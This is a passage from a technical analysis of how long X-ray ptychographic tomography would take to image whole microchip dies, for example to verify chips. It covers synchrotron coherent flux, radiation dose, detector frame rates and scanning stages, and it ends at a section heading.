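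Over a decade, progress in three dimensions has been modest compared with what a whole die would require. *Coherent imaging at the diffraction limit* describes a scan of porous glass from around 2014 that used the Swiss group's procedure and reached 22 nanometres at about 3,000 elements per second. The rate in 2024 was less than five times higher. This somewhat understates the gain, because under the fourth-power law the number of photons per element is inversely proportional to the element's size. Correcting for that makes the gain about 25-fold, but bringing the fine scan down to 100 hours per square centimetre would take a 48,000-fold gain.

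### Scans since 2024

The newest chip scan is no larger. Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (2026), in *BeST*, imaged part of a commercial microcontroller at DESY, a research centre in Hamburg. The chip comes from the 40-nanometre generation, so it is closer to die B than to die A. The reconstructed volume measured about 42 by 42 by 6 micrometres, and the edges they examined were about 23 nanometres wide. They give no acquisition time, but they recorded 2,116 frames at each of 240 angles, or about half a million frames in total. At the Swiss fine scan's 0.138 seconds per frame, this would have taken 19 hours, which extrapolates to roughly 1.1 million hours per square centimetre.

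The DESY scan also had a problem that could get worse over larger areas. The usual procedure, which reconstructs each projection separately and then combines them, produced an image too streaky to use, probably because of small errors in the recorded scan positions. Fitting all the frames to a single three-dimensional model recovered the wiring, using positions that differed from the recorded ones by about 12.5 nanometres on average. Positioning errors smaller than the finest detail can therefore make the usual reconstruction unusable, even on a patch 42 micrometres wide.

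The Swiss group does not seem to have gone beyond its 2024 result either. Holler (2026), in *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS*, still presents the 4-nanometre image as the instrument's main achievement. However, the group's beamline has been undergoing an upgrade. In mid-2026 the Paul Scherrer Institut was still commissioning the beamline, had postponed installing mirrors, and could not yet say how well it would perform. The lack of a larger Swiss scan is therefore weak evidence about what the upgraded beamline can do.

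### What the practitioners say

Levi and Aeppli's 2022 article describes two scans of small regions. One took 30 hours and covered about a thousandth of a square centimetre, and the other took 60 hours and covered about an eighty-thousandth. But Levi and Aeppli begin the article by saying that they have made it possible to map the entire interconnect structure of even the most advanced processors, and that this currently takes "more than a day". A reader could easily conclude from this that someone had scanned a whole processor in a day or two.

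The hardware can reach an area of 1.2 by 1.2 centimetres, but they write later in the article that scanning all of it at the highest resolution "would be impractical". At the fine scan's rate, it would take about 785 years.

Three years later, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that high-resolution X-ray methods "lack the necessary throughput for large-scale microchip inspection". Levi, Aeppli and Holler are co-authors. The optimists and the sceptics are therefore largely the same people, sceptical about today's instrument but optimistic about a future one.

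People who inspect chips for a living also seem to have small numbers of chips in mind. *Three-Dimensional Chip Imaging* (Woo, 2020) quotes Jason Abt of the reverse-engineering company TechInsights, who saw the main advantage of a non-destructive method in cases where samples are rare, such as checking a handful of specially made chips for trojans. Inspectors of verification chips would want something similar, but his comment doesn't cover checking thousands of them.

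### Why linear extrapolation overstates the time

However, nobody designed these scans to cover area quickly. In 2019 the Swiss group wanted to show that it could zoom in on part of a flat chip, and in 2024 it wanted to set a resolution record. The Argonne group needed a very thorough reference image for training and testing a neural network, so it overlapped neighbouring frames by 95 per cent. That took on the order of a hundred times as many frames per unit of area as the Swiss fine scan.

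Commercial pressure for whole-die scans is also weak. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* notes that chip factories need failure analysis within about a day. An engineer looking for a defect usually knows roughly where it is, so a fast scan of a small region is more useful than a complete map.

The 2019 overview scan had the most obvious room to be faster. According to the supplement, each of its 300 projections consisted of 25 patches, and each patch took 14 seconds for 35 frames. That is 0.4 seconds per frame, almost three times as long as in the fine scan, although a 500-nanometre image needs far fewer photons. The overview scan's rate of 3.8 years per square centimetre is therefore a poor estimate of how fast a coarse scan could be.

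Combining what different groups have already done could provide some of the savings. At the frame spacing of the Swiss fine scan, die A needs about 50 billion frames. Recording them at Argonne's 500 frames per second would take 28,000 hours, or a little over three years. This would require a beam some 50 times brighter than the Swiss one, because each frame would last 2 milliseconds instead of 100. The Swiss group also objects that image quality suffers if the chip moves by more than one resolution element per frame, and here it would move much further, because the frames are more than a micrometre apart. The two savings therefore do not simply multiply, and three years is optimistic for this combination.

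Groups that aim for speed have scanned faster. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022), in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, recorded up to 9,000 frames per second at Diamond, the British synchrotron, and scanned up to 273 square micrometres per second in two dimensions. At that speed, one projection of a square centimetre would take about 100 hours. A new microscope at Brookhaven National Laboratory makes three-dimensional images in an hour instead of a day, according to the Department of Energy's *One Day's Work in an Hour* (2026). It resolved details under 20 nanometres in three dimensions on a microelectronics specimen. Neither speed converts directly into a time for die A, because the Diamond figure is for two-dimensional images and the Brookhaven figure can't be converted to a rate per square centimetre without the area imaged. The Diamond scans do show that the scans in the table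 recorded far fewer frames per second than is possible.

The 18,000-year figure is also for a scan at 4 nanometres, which is finer than the 20 nanometres die A needs. Under the fourth-power law, going from 4 to 20 nanometres divides the time by 625, to about 250,000 hours, or 28 years. If the time per element stayed the same, the time would fall only by a factor of 125, to about 140 years. Both figures are extrapolated, and neither supports the claim that a 20-nanometre scan of a square centimetre must take millennia.

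On the other hand, scanning a whole chip could take longer than a linear extrapolation predicts. The extrapolation leaves out the coarse movements between patches and the work of joining them, and it assumes that the chip and the instrument stay stable throughout. Exposure time does scale with area, but the positioning errors at DESY suggest that the other steps may take longer than this scaling predicts. The extrapolated years are a fair estimate for today's procedures, but a bad forecast for a purpose-built scanner.

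### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about flux. The optimistic forecasts multiply the gains from a brighter source and better optics to get a factor of 10,000. Physics Today reports a much smaller expected gain from the Swiss upgrade, which could "in theory" cut the 4-nanometre scan from 40 hours to one. The same factor of 40 would cut the extrapolated time for die A from 250,000 hours to about 6,200, which is still eight and a half months for one chip. This forecast assumes that the rest of the instrument can keep up.

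Whether the instrument can keep up with a brighter beam depends mainly on the detector and the stage. At Argonne, recording frames took up 93 per cent of the scan time, so a brighter beam would have shortened the scan very little unless the detector also ran faster. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the potential of ptychographic imaging with upgraded coherent sources*, expect the new sources to speed up imaging by several orders of magnitude, but only if instruments and algorithms also improve. With a prototype detector running at 20,000 frames per second, they scanned battery particles about 10 micrometres across in a few minutes.

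Computing can take longer than the scan. The Argonne group spent 12.5 hours recording data and 362 hours turning the frames into projections on eight graphics processors. It estimated that a piece of chip measuring 100 by 100 by 5 micrometres would take more than two months in all. A square centimetre contains 10,000 such pieces, so the same eight processors would need over 1,600 years. More computers would shorten this by processing different pieces at the same time, although a single beam cannot scan them that way. The DESY reconstruction took 35 hours on one newer processor. At that rate, a square centimetre would need about two million processor-hours, which is a large amount but could be bought.

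The remaining disagreement is over how much an inspector has to measure. The Swiss fine scan used 2,872 angles, the Argonne scan 349 and the DESY scan 240, though at different resolutions and with different geometries. Kang, Wu and colleagues used their neural network to get a comparable image from 29 of the 349 angles, and Aidukas and colleagues hope to save time by exploiting the regular, layered structure of chips. Such methods could shorten a scan without new hardware, but they rely on the chip being built much as chips usually are, which an inspector looking for a hidden change cannot assume.

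## How much coherent flux upgraded synchrotrons deliver

Forecasts of whole-die scans in hours assume a beam about 10,000 times stronger than the one used for the Swiss scans. *cSAXS @ SLS-2* (Menzel, 2018) divides that factor among four upgrades to cSAXS, the Swiss group's beamline. A new electron ring would raise the coherent flux about 32-fold, and a new magnet array in front of the beamline would multiply it by about 3, for a combined factor of about 100. A wider band of wavelengths and better focusing optics would each contribute another factor of 10.

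With that gain, the 2017 scan of an Intel pillar would take 8 seconds instead of 22 hours. In 22 hours, the beamline could scan 10,000 times the volume at the same 14-nanometre resolution, enough to cover a little over 2 square millimetres of a layer 8 micrometres deep. The forecast is therefore about 1,000 hours per square centimetre at 14 nanometres, or roughly 240 at 20 nanometres under the fourth-power law.

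Most of the gain depends on the beamline. Menzel estimated that moving the old beamline to the new ring almost unchanged would raise its flux only about tenfold. Getting the full 10,000-fold gain meant redesigning the beamline, for about 4 million Swiss francs plus staff.

### Brightness, wavelength and the electron beam

Brightness, or brilliance, is the number of photons a source emits per second, divided by the area they come from, the range of angles they spread into and the width of the wavelength band. Waves that leave a narrow opening always spread out, and the narrower the opening, the more they spread. For a perfectly coherent beam, the width multiplied by the angle of spread comes to about one wavelength, λ. A beam with a larger product behaves like many coherent beams side by side, whose interference patterns blur one another. Experimenters therefore use slits to cut the beam down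 until the product is about λ both horizontally and vertically. The coherent flux that remains is

Φ = B λ²

where B is the brightness.

For the electrons, the same product of width and spread is called the emittance. In the old Swiss ring it was 5,500 picometre-radians horizontally, while the X-rays in the Swiss chip scans had a wavelength of 200 picometres, so slits had to block most of the light. Bunk (2008) calculated that the beamline received about 10¹² photons per second at 12.4 keV, of which 5 × 10⁹, or half a per cent, were coherent.

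Electrons spread out because they emit X-rays at random as they go round a bend. An electron that has just lost energy turns more sharply than its neighbours and drifts away from them. A multi-bend lattice reduces this drift by replacing a few sharp bends with many gentle ones and refocusing the electrons in between. Emittance falls roughly with the cube of the angle of each bend. For the upgraded Swiss ring, SLS 2.0, Willmott (2024) counts 1,007 magnets in place of 388 and gives the new emittance as 157 picometre-radians, 35 times smaller than before. The ring now has seven bends per arc instead of three, which by the cube rule accounts for a factor of 13, and specially shaped magnets provide most of the rest.

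Lowering the electrons' emittance helps only up to a point. According to *SLS 2.0 upgrade*, once it is as small as the emittance of the X-rays themselves, the source is limited by diffraction rather than by the electron beam.

### A hundredfold from the ring and its magnets

The X-rays for a beamline like cSAXS come from an undulator, a row of magnets with alternating poles that makes the electrons wiggle. A thinner electron beam lets the magnets sit closer to it, where they act on it more strongly. Roesner, Raabe and colleagues (2024), in *The concept for hard X-ray beamline optics at SLS 2.0*, expect the ring and undulator together to raise the brightness at cSAXS by a factor of 60 to 300, depending on photon energy. The Paul Scherrer Institute promises a factor of up to 1,000 at some beamlines, which, like the cSAXS figures, is a design value.

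The ring itself works. *SLS 2.0 Commissioning Progress* (Aiba) reports that commissioning began in January 2025 and that the ring reached its planned current of 400 milliamperes within three months. Armborst (2026) reports two weeks of trial use in July 2025 and a month of service for outside users at the end of the year, with twelve beamlines in operation. The smaller emittance alone would account for the 40-fold speedup that *Physics Today* reported as possible for the 4-nanometre scan.

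The stronger source also produces more heat. The new undulators emit up to 8.9 kilowatts, compared with 5.0 before. Because the useful part of the beam is so narrow, slits can remove nearly all of this power, and Roesner and colleagues expect less than 100 watts to reach the optics in normal use. But the power per unit area at the centre of the beam triples, so liquid nitrogen has to cool the first optical element, and pumping the nitrogen causes vibrations. Such cooling systems can make the beam drift by up to tens of nanometres at the Chinese synchrotron HEPS, according to *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography*. An unstable beam also limited the Swiss group's resolution for years. Holler says the group also built a fast shutter to cope with the expected power.

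### Tenfold or more from a wider band

The silicon crystals that filter the beam at most beamlines discard nearly all of the undulator's output. A multilayer mirror, a stack of alternating heavy and light films, passes a much wider band. Roesner and colleagues list three coatings, measured at 8 keV, with bandwidths of 1.1 to 3.0 per cent that reflect 74 to 82 per cent of the light. The beam bounces off two such mirrors, so 55 to 68 per cent gets through. Those coatings are on a different Swiss beamline, but cSAXS is due to get its own pair of multilayer mirrors. In mid-2026 the Paul Scherrer Institute listed only one bandwidth for cSAXS, below 0.02 per cent, which is what a crystal passes.

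Roesner and colleagues expect an almost hundredfold gain from this step, whereas Menzel counted only the "sufficiently" coherent part of the flux and got a tenfold gain. Both arrive at a total gain of up to 10,000-fold, but Roesner and colleagues include no gain from focusing optics, so the agreement is weaker support for that total than it appears.

The disadvantage of a wide band is that it blurs the diffraction pattern. The pattern's size is proportional to the wavelength, so a 1 per cent spread in wavelength smears its outer edge, where the finest detail is, by 1 per cent of its radius. The smear is harmless as long as it is narrower than the pattern's fringes, which get finer as the spot on the chip gets wider. The maximum tolerable bandwidth is roughly 2d/w, where d is the resolution and w is the width of the spot. At a resolution of 20 nanometres, the limit is 1 per cent for a 4-micrometre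 spot and 0.4 per cent for a 10-micrometre spot. At 4 nanometres, it is only 0.2 per cent even for the smaller spot. This is a problem for imaging large areas, which requires wide spots to keep the number of frames down.

Software can model several wavelengths at once and undo some of the blur, but this takes more computing. Menzel notes that this has worked particularly well for samples that affect all the wavelengths in the band the same way. Copper should do so, except near 9 keV, where its absorption jumps.

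### Tenfold from focusing optics

The Swiss group has focused its beam with zone plates, discs of fine gold rings that bend X-rays by diffraction. Most of the light never reaches the focus. *Soft X-ray Reflection Ptychography* (2026) reports that at the Advanced Light Source in California, about 10¹¹ coherent photons per second arrived at the zone plate and about 10⁹ arrived at the sample, a loss of 99 per cent. The photon energy was 1 keV, far too low to get through a chip, but zone plates are also inefficient at high energies. Li, Kahnt and colleagues (2024), in *X-ray multibeam ptychography at up to 20 keV*, put the efficiency of zone plates below 10 per cent above 12 keV.

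A zone plate also focuses each wavelength at a different distance. The standard zone plate at cSAXS is 120 micrometres across with outer rings 60 nanometres wide, which gives a focal length of 36 millimetres at 6.2 keV. A 1 per cent band would spread the focus over more than a third of a millimetre, several times the depth of focus, so the wide band has to be introduced together with the better optics.

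Curved mirrors focus all wavelengths to the same point and absorb much less light than zone plates. But X-rays reflect off them only at grazing angles, so they focus less sharply than the best zone plates and send less light to the wide angles that carry fine detail. They also do not filter out incoherent light. Slits can, but according to the HEPS paper they often reduce flux by several orders of magnitude. The HEPS team instead reached its record with software that treats the beam as a mixture of coherent parts, which is good evidence that mirrors can work without slits. cSAXS was still waiting for its mirrors in mid-2026, so it had not yet gained anything from this factor.

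### Measured flux so far

Argonne's Advanced Photon Source first sent X-rays from its new ring to a beamline in June 2024. According to 商傳媒's *美阿貢實驗室先進光子源升級有成 能源部表彰十年科研團隊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Argonne completed the upgrade in 2026, making the X-rays up to 500 times brighter and adding nine experimental stations. The European Synchrotron (ESRF) in Grenoble has run its rebuilt ring, the EBS, since 2020.

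Coherent flux at the sample depends on each beamline's crystal, mirrors, slits and lens as well as on the brightness of the source, so brightness figures like Argonne's do not measure what reaches a chip. Measured values for the rebuilt rings are scarce. In mid-2026, the Paul Scherrer Institute listed both the total and coherent flux of its cSAXS beamline as "t.b.d."

The table shows the gap between the designs and the measurements. The design values for cSAXS are Bunk's calculated flux multiplied by the gains that Roesner and colleagues expect. The value for the old Advanced Photon Source comes from the exposure used for the 2017 chip images.

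| Beamline | Photon energy | Photons per second | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| cSAXS before the upgrade | 12.4 keV | 5 × 10⁹, without focusing losses | calculated |
| Advanced Photon Source before the upgrade | 10 keV | 4 × 10⁸ at the chip | inferred from a scan |
| Advanced Light Source | 1 keV | 10⁹ at the sample | reported |
| HEPS | 12.4 keV | 3.7 × 10⁸ on the detector | measured |
| cSAXS after the upgrade, with crystal | 12.4 keV | 3 × 10¹¹ to 1.5 × 10¹², without focusing losses | design |
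| cSAXS after the upgrade, with multilayer | 12.4 keV | 5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹³, without focusing losses | design |

The HEPS figure is surprisingly low. Each one-second frame contained about 370 million photons, no more than the old Advanced Photon Source delivered per second in 2017. The HEPS team was trying to achieve high resolution on a test chart rather than speed, so its beamline can probably do better. Still, no measurement in the table from a fourth-generation ring is close to the 10¹³ photons per second that the fastest forecasts require.

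### Photon energy and silicon thickness

The penetration depth of about 30 micrometres that Levi and Aeppli give applies to the Swiss scans at 6.2 keV. In silicon, the depth grows roughly with the cube of the photon energy, to about 125 micrometres at 10 keV and a millimetre at 20 keV. *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* recommends an energy at which the penetration depth about equals the beam's path through the specimen. For a die thinned to 20 micrometres and tilted to 61 degrees, that energy is about 7 keV. An unthinned die, with three-quarters of a millimetre of silicon, would need about 18 keV face-on and 23 keV at the same tilt. cSAXS is designed for 6 to 25 keV, so 23 keV is close to its upper limit.

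Scans take longer at higher energies for two reasons. The phase shift from a wire is inversely proportional to the photon energy, so the number of photons needed grows with the square of the energy. At equal brightness, the coherent flux also falls with the square of the energy. The scan time therefore grows with the fourth power of the energy, and going from 6.2 to 23 keV would lengthen it well over a hundredfold. Grinding away the back of the die, which lets an inspector use the lower energy, saves about as much time as the new ring and undulator do.

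Intermediate thicknesses are a reasonable compromise. *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* cites an image made at Argonne that reached a resolution of 8 nanometres through 130 micrometres of silicon, though this image was also flat. A die of that thickness would be more than six times as thick as the Swiss one and easier to handle.

### Several beams at once

Multibeam ptychography uses several coherent parts of an incoherent beam, where single-beam ptychography keeps one and blocks the rest. An array of lenses focuses the parts onto different spots on the chip, and light scattered from all the spots reaches the same detector at once. Li and colleagues gave each beam its own phase plate, a small printed relief that changes the wave in a distinctive way, so that software could separate the overlapping patterns.

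The array had 12 towers, each a stack of 30 tiny plastic lenses printed with a laser. At the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg, with 13 keV photons, the 12 beams covered an area of 95 by 125 micrometres while the stage moved over only 35 by 35 micrometres. The resolution on a test chart was 35 nanometres, practically the same as the 34 nanometres achieved with a single beam. All 12 beams were also used to scan a microchip, though only from one direction.

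At the ESRF's rebuilt ring, the researchers used 20 keV X-rays, at which silicon is more transparent, and could use no more than six beams. The resolution was 69 nanometres. The source was bright enough, but the only suitable detector could count at most 12,518 photons per pixel in an exposure, so better detectors would help.

Multibeam scanning suits a flat chip well, since there is always more area to scan next to the spot. But its gain cannot simply be multiplied by the gain from a new ring. If half a per cent of the light is coherent, as in Bunk's calculation, the light could in principle form 200 coherent beams. A new ring gets much of its gain by making a larger share of the light coherent, so its light can form fewer such beams.

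### Scan times for die A

The photon count for die A was 2.1 × 10¹⁷, based on 10 keV photons and 240 micrometres of silicon viewed face-on. A thinned die needs fewer photons. At 6.2 keV, 20 nanometres of copper shifts the phase by 0.0187 radians, so the formula n ≈ 25/(2φ²) gives 36,000 photons per element. Only about a quarter of the photons get through the thinned, tilted silicon, so each element needs 140,000 and the whole die needs 3.5 × 10¹⁶.

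Dividing these totals by the flux gives the times below. Die A covers 1 square centimetre, so its times are also the hours needed per square centimetre at 20 nanometres. The entries for 10⁹ photons per second are extrapolations, because beams of about that strength already exist. The other entries are forecasts.

| Coherent photons per second at the chip | Thinned die, 6.2 keV, tilted | 240 µm of silicon, 10 keV, face-on |
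|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 9,700 hours (1.1 years) | 58,000 hours (6.7 years) |
| 10¹¹ | 97 hours | 580 hours |
| 10¹² | 10 hours | 58 hours |
| 10¹³ | 1 hour | 6 hours |

The times assume that the scan uses every photon perfectly, but real scans fall far short of that. The old Swiss beam probably put roughly 10⁹ photons per second on the chip, based on Bunk's figure adjusted for the longer wavelength and the losses in the zone plate. The fine scan on that beam ran at a measured rate of 4.8 million hours per square centimetre, about 500 times slower than the table implies. Stage stops took up less than a third of the scan, so they explain little of the difference. If the estimate of the flux is roughly right, the scan must have used several hundred times as many photons per element as the model requires. Some of the surplus was probably wasted because the beam wobbled, and some may have been needed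 to separate the layers in depth.

This explains why a 10,000-fold gain leads to such different forecasts. The gain would bring the old Swiss beam to about 10¹³ photons per second. At that rate, imaging a thinned die A would take about an hour when estimated from the photon count, but about 400 hours when scaled down from the fine scan. Source upgrades don't close that gap, because it depends on how efficiently a scan uses its photons.

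The rest of the instrument also has to be fast enough to use the extra flux. Batey (2024), in *Sub-hour 3D ptychography at I13-1*, told a conference that turning that flux into scientific throughput "remains a challenge".

### The radiation dose

A stronger beam delivers the same number of photons sooner, so it shortens the scan without reducing the radiation dose. The dose in a wire is

D = F E (μ/ρ)

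where F is the number of photons per unit area, E the energy of each and μ/ρ the absorption per unit mass of copper. Time does not appear in the formula. For a thinned die at 6.2 keV and 20 nanometres, F is about 350 photons per square nanometre, and standard absorption tables put the dose in the copper at about 4 million gray. It would be the same whether the scan took a year or an hour.

Under the fourth-power law, the dose rises to about 60 million gray at 10 nanometres and 1 billion gray at 5 nanometres. Du, Jacobsen and their co-authors use 1 billion gray as the ceiling in *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens*. With 240 micrometres of silicon and 10 keV photons, the dose reaches that ceiling at about 11 nanometres, partly because copper absorbs X-rays much more strongly above 9 keV.

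These are minimum doses. If the Swiss fine scan used several hundred times as many photons as the model requires, it deposited around 10⁹ gray at 19 nanometres, and the wiring still showed clearly. The ceiling is also approximate, and the paper it comes from cites frozen algae that hardly changed at 2 × 10⁹ gray in images with 30-nanometre resolution. But a scan at 2 nanometres would need at least 4 × 10¹⁰ gray, even for a thinned die.

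The ceiling depends on whether the structure holds still long enough to be imaged. Transistors stop working at much lower doses, because radiation traps charge in their insulating layers and changes the voltage at which they switch. Ordinary commercial chips can begin to fail after a few hundred gray, while circuits designed for particle colliders aim to survive several million. Even at the 50-nanometre resolution that die B needs, the minimum dose for a thinned die is about 100,000 gray. A verification chip scanned this way would therefore probably be unusable afterwards, unless its designers had hardened it or heating could repair the damage.

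## How fast detectors and scanning stages can run

A beam of 10¹² coherent photons per second can scan die A in about 10 hours if the detector records frames fast enough. A brighter beam won't shorten the scan if the detector is already at its maximum frame rate, because each frame will just collect more photons than necessary.

### Counting the frames

If a die has area A, each beam position accounts for an area a, and the scan uses N projections, then

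frames = (A / a) × N

The Swiss data set of Kang and colleagues gives realistic values. They covered a field of 26.2 by 38.2 micrometres, about 1,000 square micrometres, with around 200 positions, or one per 5 square micrometres. The spots overlap, so each covers a larger area than that. At this spacing, a square centimetre requires 20 million positions per projection, or 40 billion frames for 2,000 projections. The finer Swiss scan gave a similar figure of about 50 billion.

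The number of frames depends heavily on the overlap. The much denser Argonne scan by Kang and colleagues works out to 900 billion frames per square centimetre, more than twenty times the Swiss figure.

A thinned die A needs at least 3.5 × 10¹⁶ photons, or about 900,000 for each of the 40 billion frames. A beam of 10⁹ photons per second delivers 900,000 in roughly a millisecond, so a detector running at 1,100 frames per second could keep up. The detector would have to run at 1.1 million frames per second for a beam of 10¹² photons per second, and at 11 million for a beam of 10¹³.

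At 1,250 frames per second, each frame lasts 0.8 milliseconds, and the 10¹² beam delivers about 900 times as many photons as the frame needs. The extra photons would reduce noise in the image but raise the minimum dose in the copper from 4 million gray to almost 4 billion, well above the limit of roughly 1 billion. The operators would have to dim the beam, losing most of the benefit of the new synchrotron.

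### What limits a detector

The detectors in most of these scans count individual photons. Each pixel has its own counter, and the detector has to read out every count before it can reuse the counters. The readout time therefore grows with the number of pixels and the number of bits per count.

*SELUN* (2026) describes a detector that the Swiss manufacturer DECTRIS designed for the new synchrotrons. It has 192 by 192 pixels with 12-bit counters and runs at 20,000 frames per second, which produces 8.8 gigabits per second, nearly all that its 10-gigabit optical fibre can carry. Two kinds of compression together raise the rate to 120,000 frames per second. Shortening each count to 8 bits makes the detector one and a half times as fast but introduces rounding errors below about 3 per cent. Adding pixels together in groups of four makes it another four times as fast but reduces the frame to 96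 by 96 pixels.

Pixels also miss photons that arrive too close together. SELUN's silicon version loses 10 per cent of its counts at 16 to 24 million photons per second per pixel, depending on the photon energy, and correcting for the loss becomes unreliable at 65 to 90 million. About a quarter of a beam of 10¹³ photons per second would get through a thinned, tilted die. Spread evenly over the whole detector, that light would deliver 68 million photons per second to each pixel, but in a real diffraction pattern most of it falls in a bright central disc, where pixels would receive more. DECTRIS also considers the silicon version safe to use only from 8 to 30 keV, and the Swiss chip scans used 6.2 keV.

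The count rate looks like the easier limit to overcome. Hatsui (2024), in *Development of 5.04 Mpixel CITIUS detector for high-resolution ptychography*, reports that CITIUS, a Japanese detector, can handle a billion photons per second per pixel at 10 keV. The synchrotron version runs at 26,100 frames per second, while a 20.2-megapixel system for an X-ray laser runs at only 5,000 frames per second.

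Some detectors already approach or exceed the million frames per second that *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* calls for, but in bursts. Rigaku's *Performance Evaluation of the High Frame Rate Detector XSPA* reports 970,000 frames per second in burst mode but 56,000 in continuous use. According to *High frame rate RIXS spectroscopy using a JUNGFRAU detector with an iLGAD* (2025), three groups built imaging detectors that reach 4.5 million frames per second for the European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg. The laser fires in short trains of pulses, so those detectors can store a limited number of frames on the detector chip and send them out before the next train. A synchrotron scan runs for hours without such pauses, so the continuous rate is the one that matters. *The Gotthard-II charge-integrating silicon microstrip detector for the FEL and synchrotron applications*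 reports 400,000 frames per second continuously, but that detector has a single row of strips, so it cannot record a two-dimensional pattern.

The table converts frame rates into scan times for 40 billion frames. The times are forecasts in hours per square centimetre at 27-nanometre voxels, and they assume that the beam, the stage and the computers all keep up with the frame rate.

| Frames per second | Where that rate comes from | Hours per cm² |
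|---|---|---|
| 500 | Argonne chip scan | 22,000 (2.5 years) |
| 1,250 | Brookhaven microscope | 8,900 (1 year) |
| 10,000 | Brookhaven microscope with a faster detector | 1,100 (46 days) |
| 26,100 | CITIUS | 430 (18 days) |
| 56,000 | XSPA, continuous | 200 (8 days) |
| 120,000 | SELUN, compressed | 93 (4 days) |
| 1,000,000 | Rate that *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* calls for | 11 |

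The SELUN row is too optimistic, because a frame with fewer pixels covers less of the chip. The width of one pixel in the finished image is

d = λz / (np)

where λ is the wavelength, z the distance to the detector, n the number of pixels across the frame and p their width. The Swiss frames were 512 pixels across, which gives 27 nanometres. To reconstruct the pattern reliably, the spot on the chip should normally be no wider than about half of n × d, or 7 micrometres in this case. With 96 pixels across, the limit falls to 1.3 micrometres, so each frame covers about a twenty-eighth of the area and die A takes over a trillion frames. At 120,000 per second that is 2,600 hours, or 110 days, instead of four.

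So it is better to compare detectors by how many pixels they read per second. A million frames per second of 256 by 256 pixels each is 66 billion pixels per second, about 60 times SELUN's best. Even at that rate, scanning die A at the Swiss overlap would take 44 hours, although the photon count in the same paper would allow a scan of less than two hours. Die B is much easier because it has a twenty-fifth of the area and can use coarser pixels and fewer angles, so SELUN could record it in under a day.

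Batey, Cipiccia and colleagues (2024) report collecting ptychography data at over 100,000 frames per second at Diamond, with projections that take less than a second and three-dimensional scans that take less than an hour. Still, Roche Morgó, who works on the same beamline, lists long scanning and processing times as the main obstacles to imaging more samples.

### The Brookhaven microscope

The stage of Brookhaven's new X-ray microscope can scan faster than its detector can record. In *A versatile high-speed x-ray microscope for sub-10 nm imaging*, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that the microscope recorded 1,250 frames per second during ptychography, the detector's maximum. The Department of Energy, which publicised the instrument in April 2026, says this is about 20 times faster than the laboratory's existing microscopes and expects 10,000 frames per second or more with a faster detector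 and a stronger beam.

The microscope focuses X-rays with multilayer Laue lenses, stacks of very thin films that bend the beam by diffraction. Laser interferometers track the stage while it moves. In initial tests, the microscope resolved details of roughly 6 nanometres in flat images and under 20 nanometres in three dimensions.

The announcement gives no volume for the microscope's one-hour three-dimensional image, but the frame rate limits its size. An hour at 1,250 frames per second yields at most 4.5 million frames. These would cover a patch just over 100 micrometres on a side at the Swiss spacing, or about 22 micrometres at the Argonne spacing. The extrapolated rate is between 8,900 and 200,000 hours per square centimetre at about 20 nanometres. The slower end seems more likely, since lenses made for a very fine focus usually produce small spots. One such microscope would need at least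 a year for die A.

### Moving the chip

If the stage stopped for each of 40 billion frames and took 0.04 seconds to settle each time, as the Swiss stage does, settling alone would take 51 years. A whole-die scanner therefore has to keep the chip moving while the detector records.

In a continuous scan, the beam sweeps across the die in parallel lines. If the lines are 2.2 micrometres apart, as the Swiss spacing suggests, they total 45 metres per projection and 89 kilometres over the whole scan. To finish in 11 hours, the beam would have to sweep at 2.2 metres per second. Deng and colleagues reached 4 millimetres per second at Argonne, with their detector running at 20,000 frames per second. At that speed, die A would take 6,200 hours, or eight and a half months.

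The stage also needs time to reverse direction after each line. Each projection has about 4,500 lines, so the full scan has almost 9 million reversals. If the stage can accelerate at g (1 g) and crosses the die at a constant speed v, a line of length L takes L/v to cross and 2v/g to turn. The total time is shortest at about 0.2 metres per second, at 0.09 seconds per line, or 220 hours for the scan. Lithography machines already move wafers that fast with nanometre accuracy, so such a stage is conceivable, though it would also have to rotate the chip. A spiral path would avoid most of the reversals.

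Blur may be a harder problem than speed. The Argonne stage moved the chip 200 nanometres during each frame, ten times the resolution die A needs. Software can allow for this by treating the frame as a blend of neighbouring beam positions. *Rapid scanning ptychography with 3D real-time position registration at HXN beamline* (Gao, 2024) describes building the chip's path into the reconstruction at Brookhaven. But at one frame per 2.2 micrometres, the chip would move more than 100 resolution elements during an exposure. Blocking the beam for most of each frame would keep the pattern sharp but waste nearly all the photons.

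Rotating the sample continuously also saves time. *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography* (Wirtensohn, Flenner and colleagues, 2026) describes a scan that sets the sample at one position, records all the angles in a single continuous turn, and then moves to the next position. The group's earlier scans stopped at every angle and stepped the sample through every position there. With the new method, the number of stops no longer depends on the number of angles, and the overhead fell by a factor of 11. The method suits their samples, which are narrow pillars. On a whole die, each frame would be badly smeared, because turning the die by the 0.18 degrees between two Swiss projections moves circuits half a centimetre from its centre by 16 micrometres.

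### Wider beams

A wider beam covers more of the chip per frame, so the scan needs fewer positions. Wirtensohn and colleagues use near-field ptychography, in which the sample sits well behind the focus, where the beam has spread out. A camera 19 metres away, with 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, records a magnified interference pattern. A smooth, wide beam gives the software too little information to reconstruct the image, so the researchers send the beam through a diamond plate covered in random laser-made pits. If the outermost fringes of the pattern miss the camera, the edges of the image lose fine detail.

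Ordinary ptychography can make the same trade. If all 5.04 million pixels of the CITIUS detector ran at 26,100 frames per second, they could record a spot about 30 micrometres wide at 27 nanometres per pixel, and die A would take 22 hours. The detector would have to be more than 20 metres from the chip, and the beam would need to be more coherent. The bandwidth can be at most 2d/w, which is only 0.13 per cent for a spot of that width at 20-nanometre resolution, so most of the tenfold gain from multilayer mirrors would be lost.

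Those 22 hours also assume that the chip can move 10 micrometres per frame. At Argonne's 200 nanometres per frame, the detector would record about 100 billion frames, which would take 1,100 hours, or 45 days. Both figures are forecasts, and the gap between them depends on how much motion blur the software can undo.

### Drift and seams

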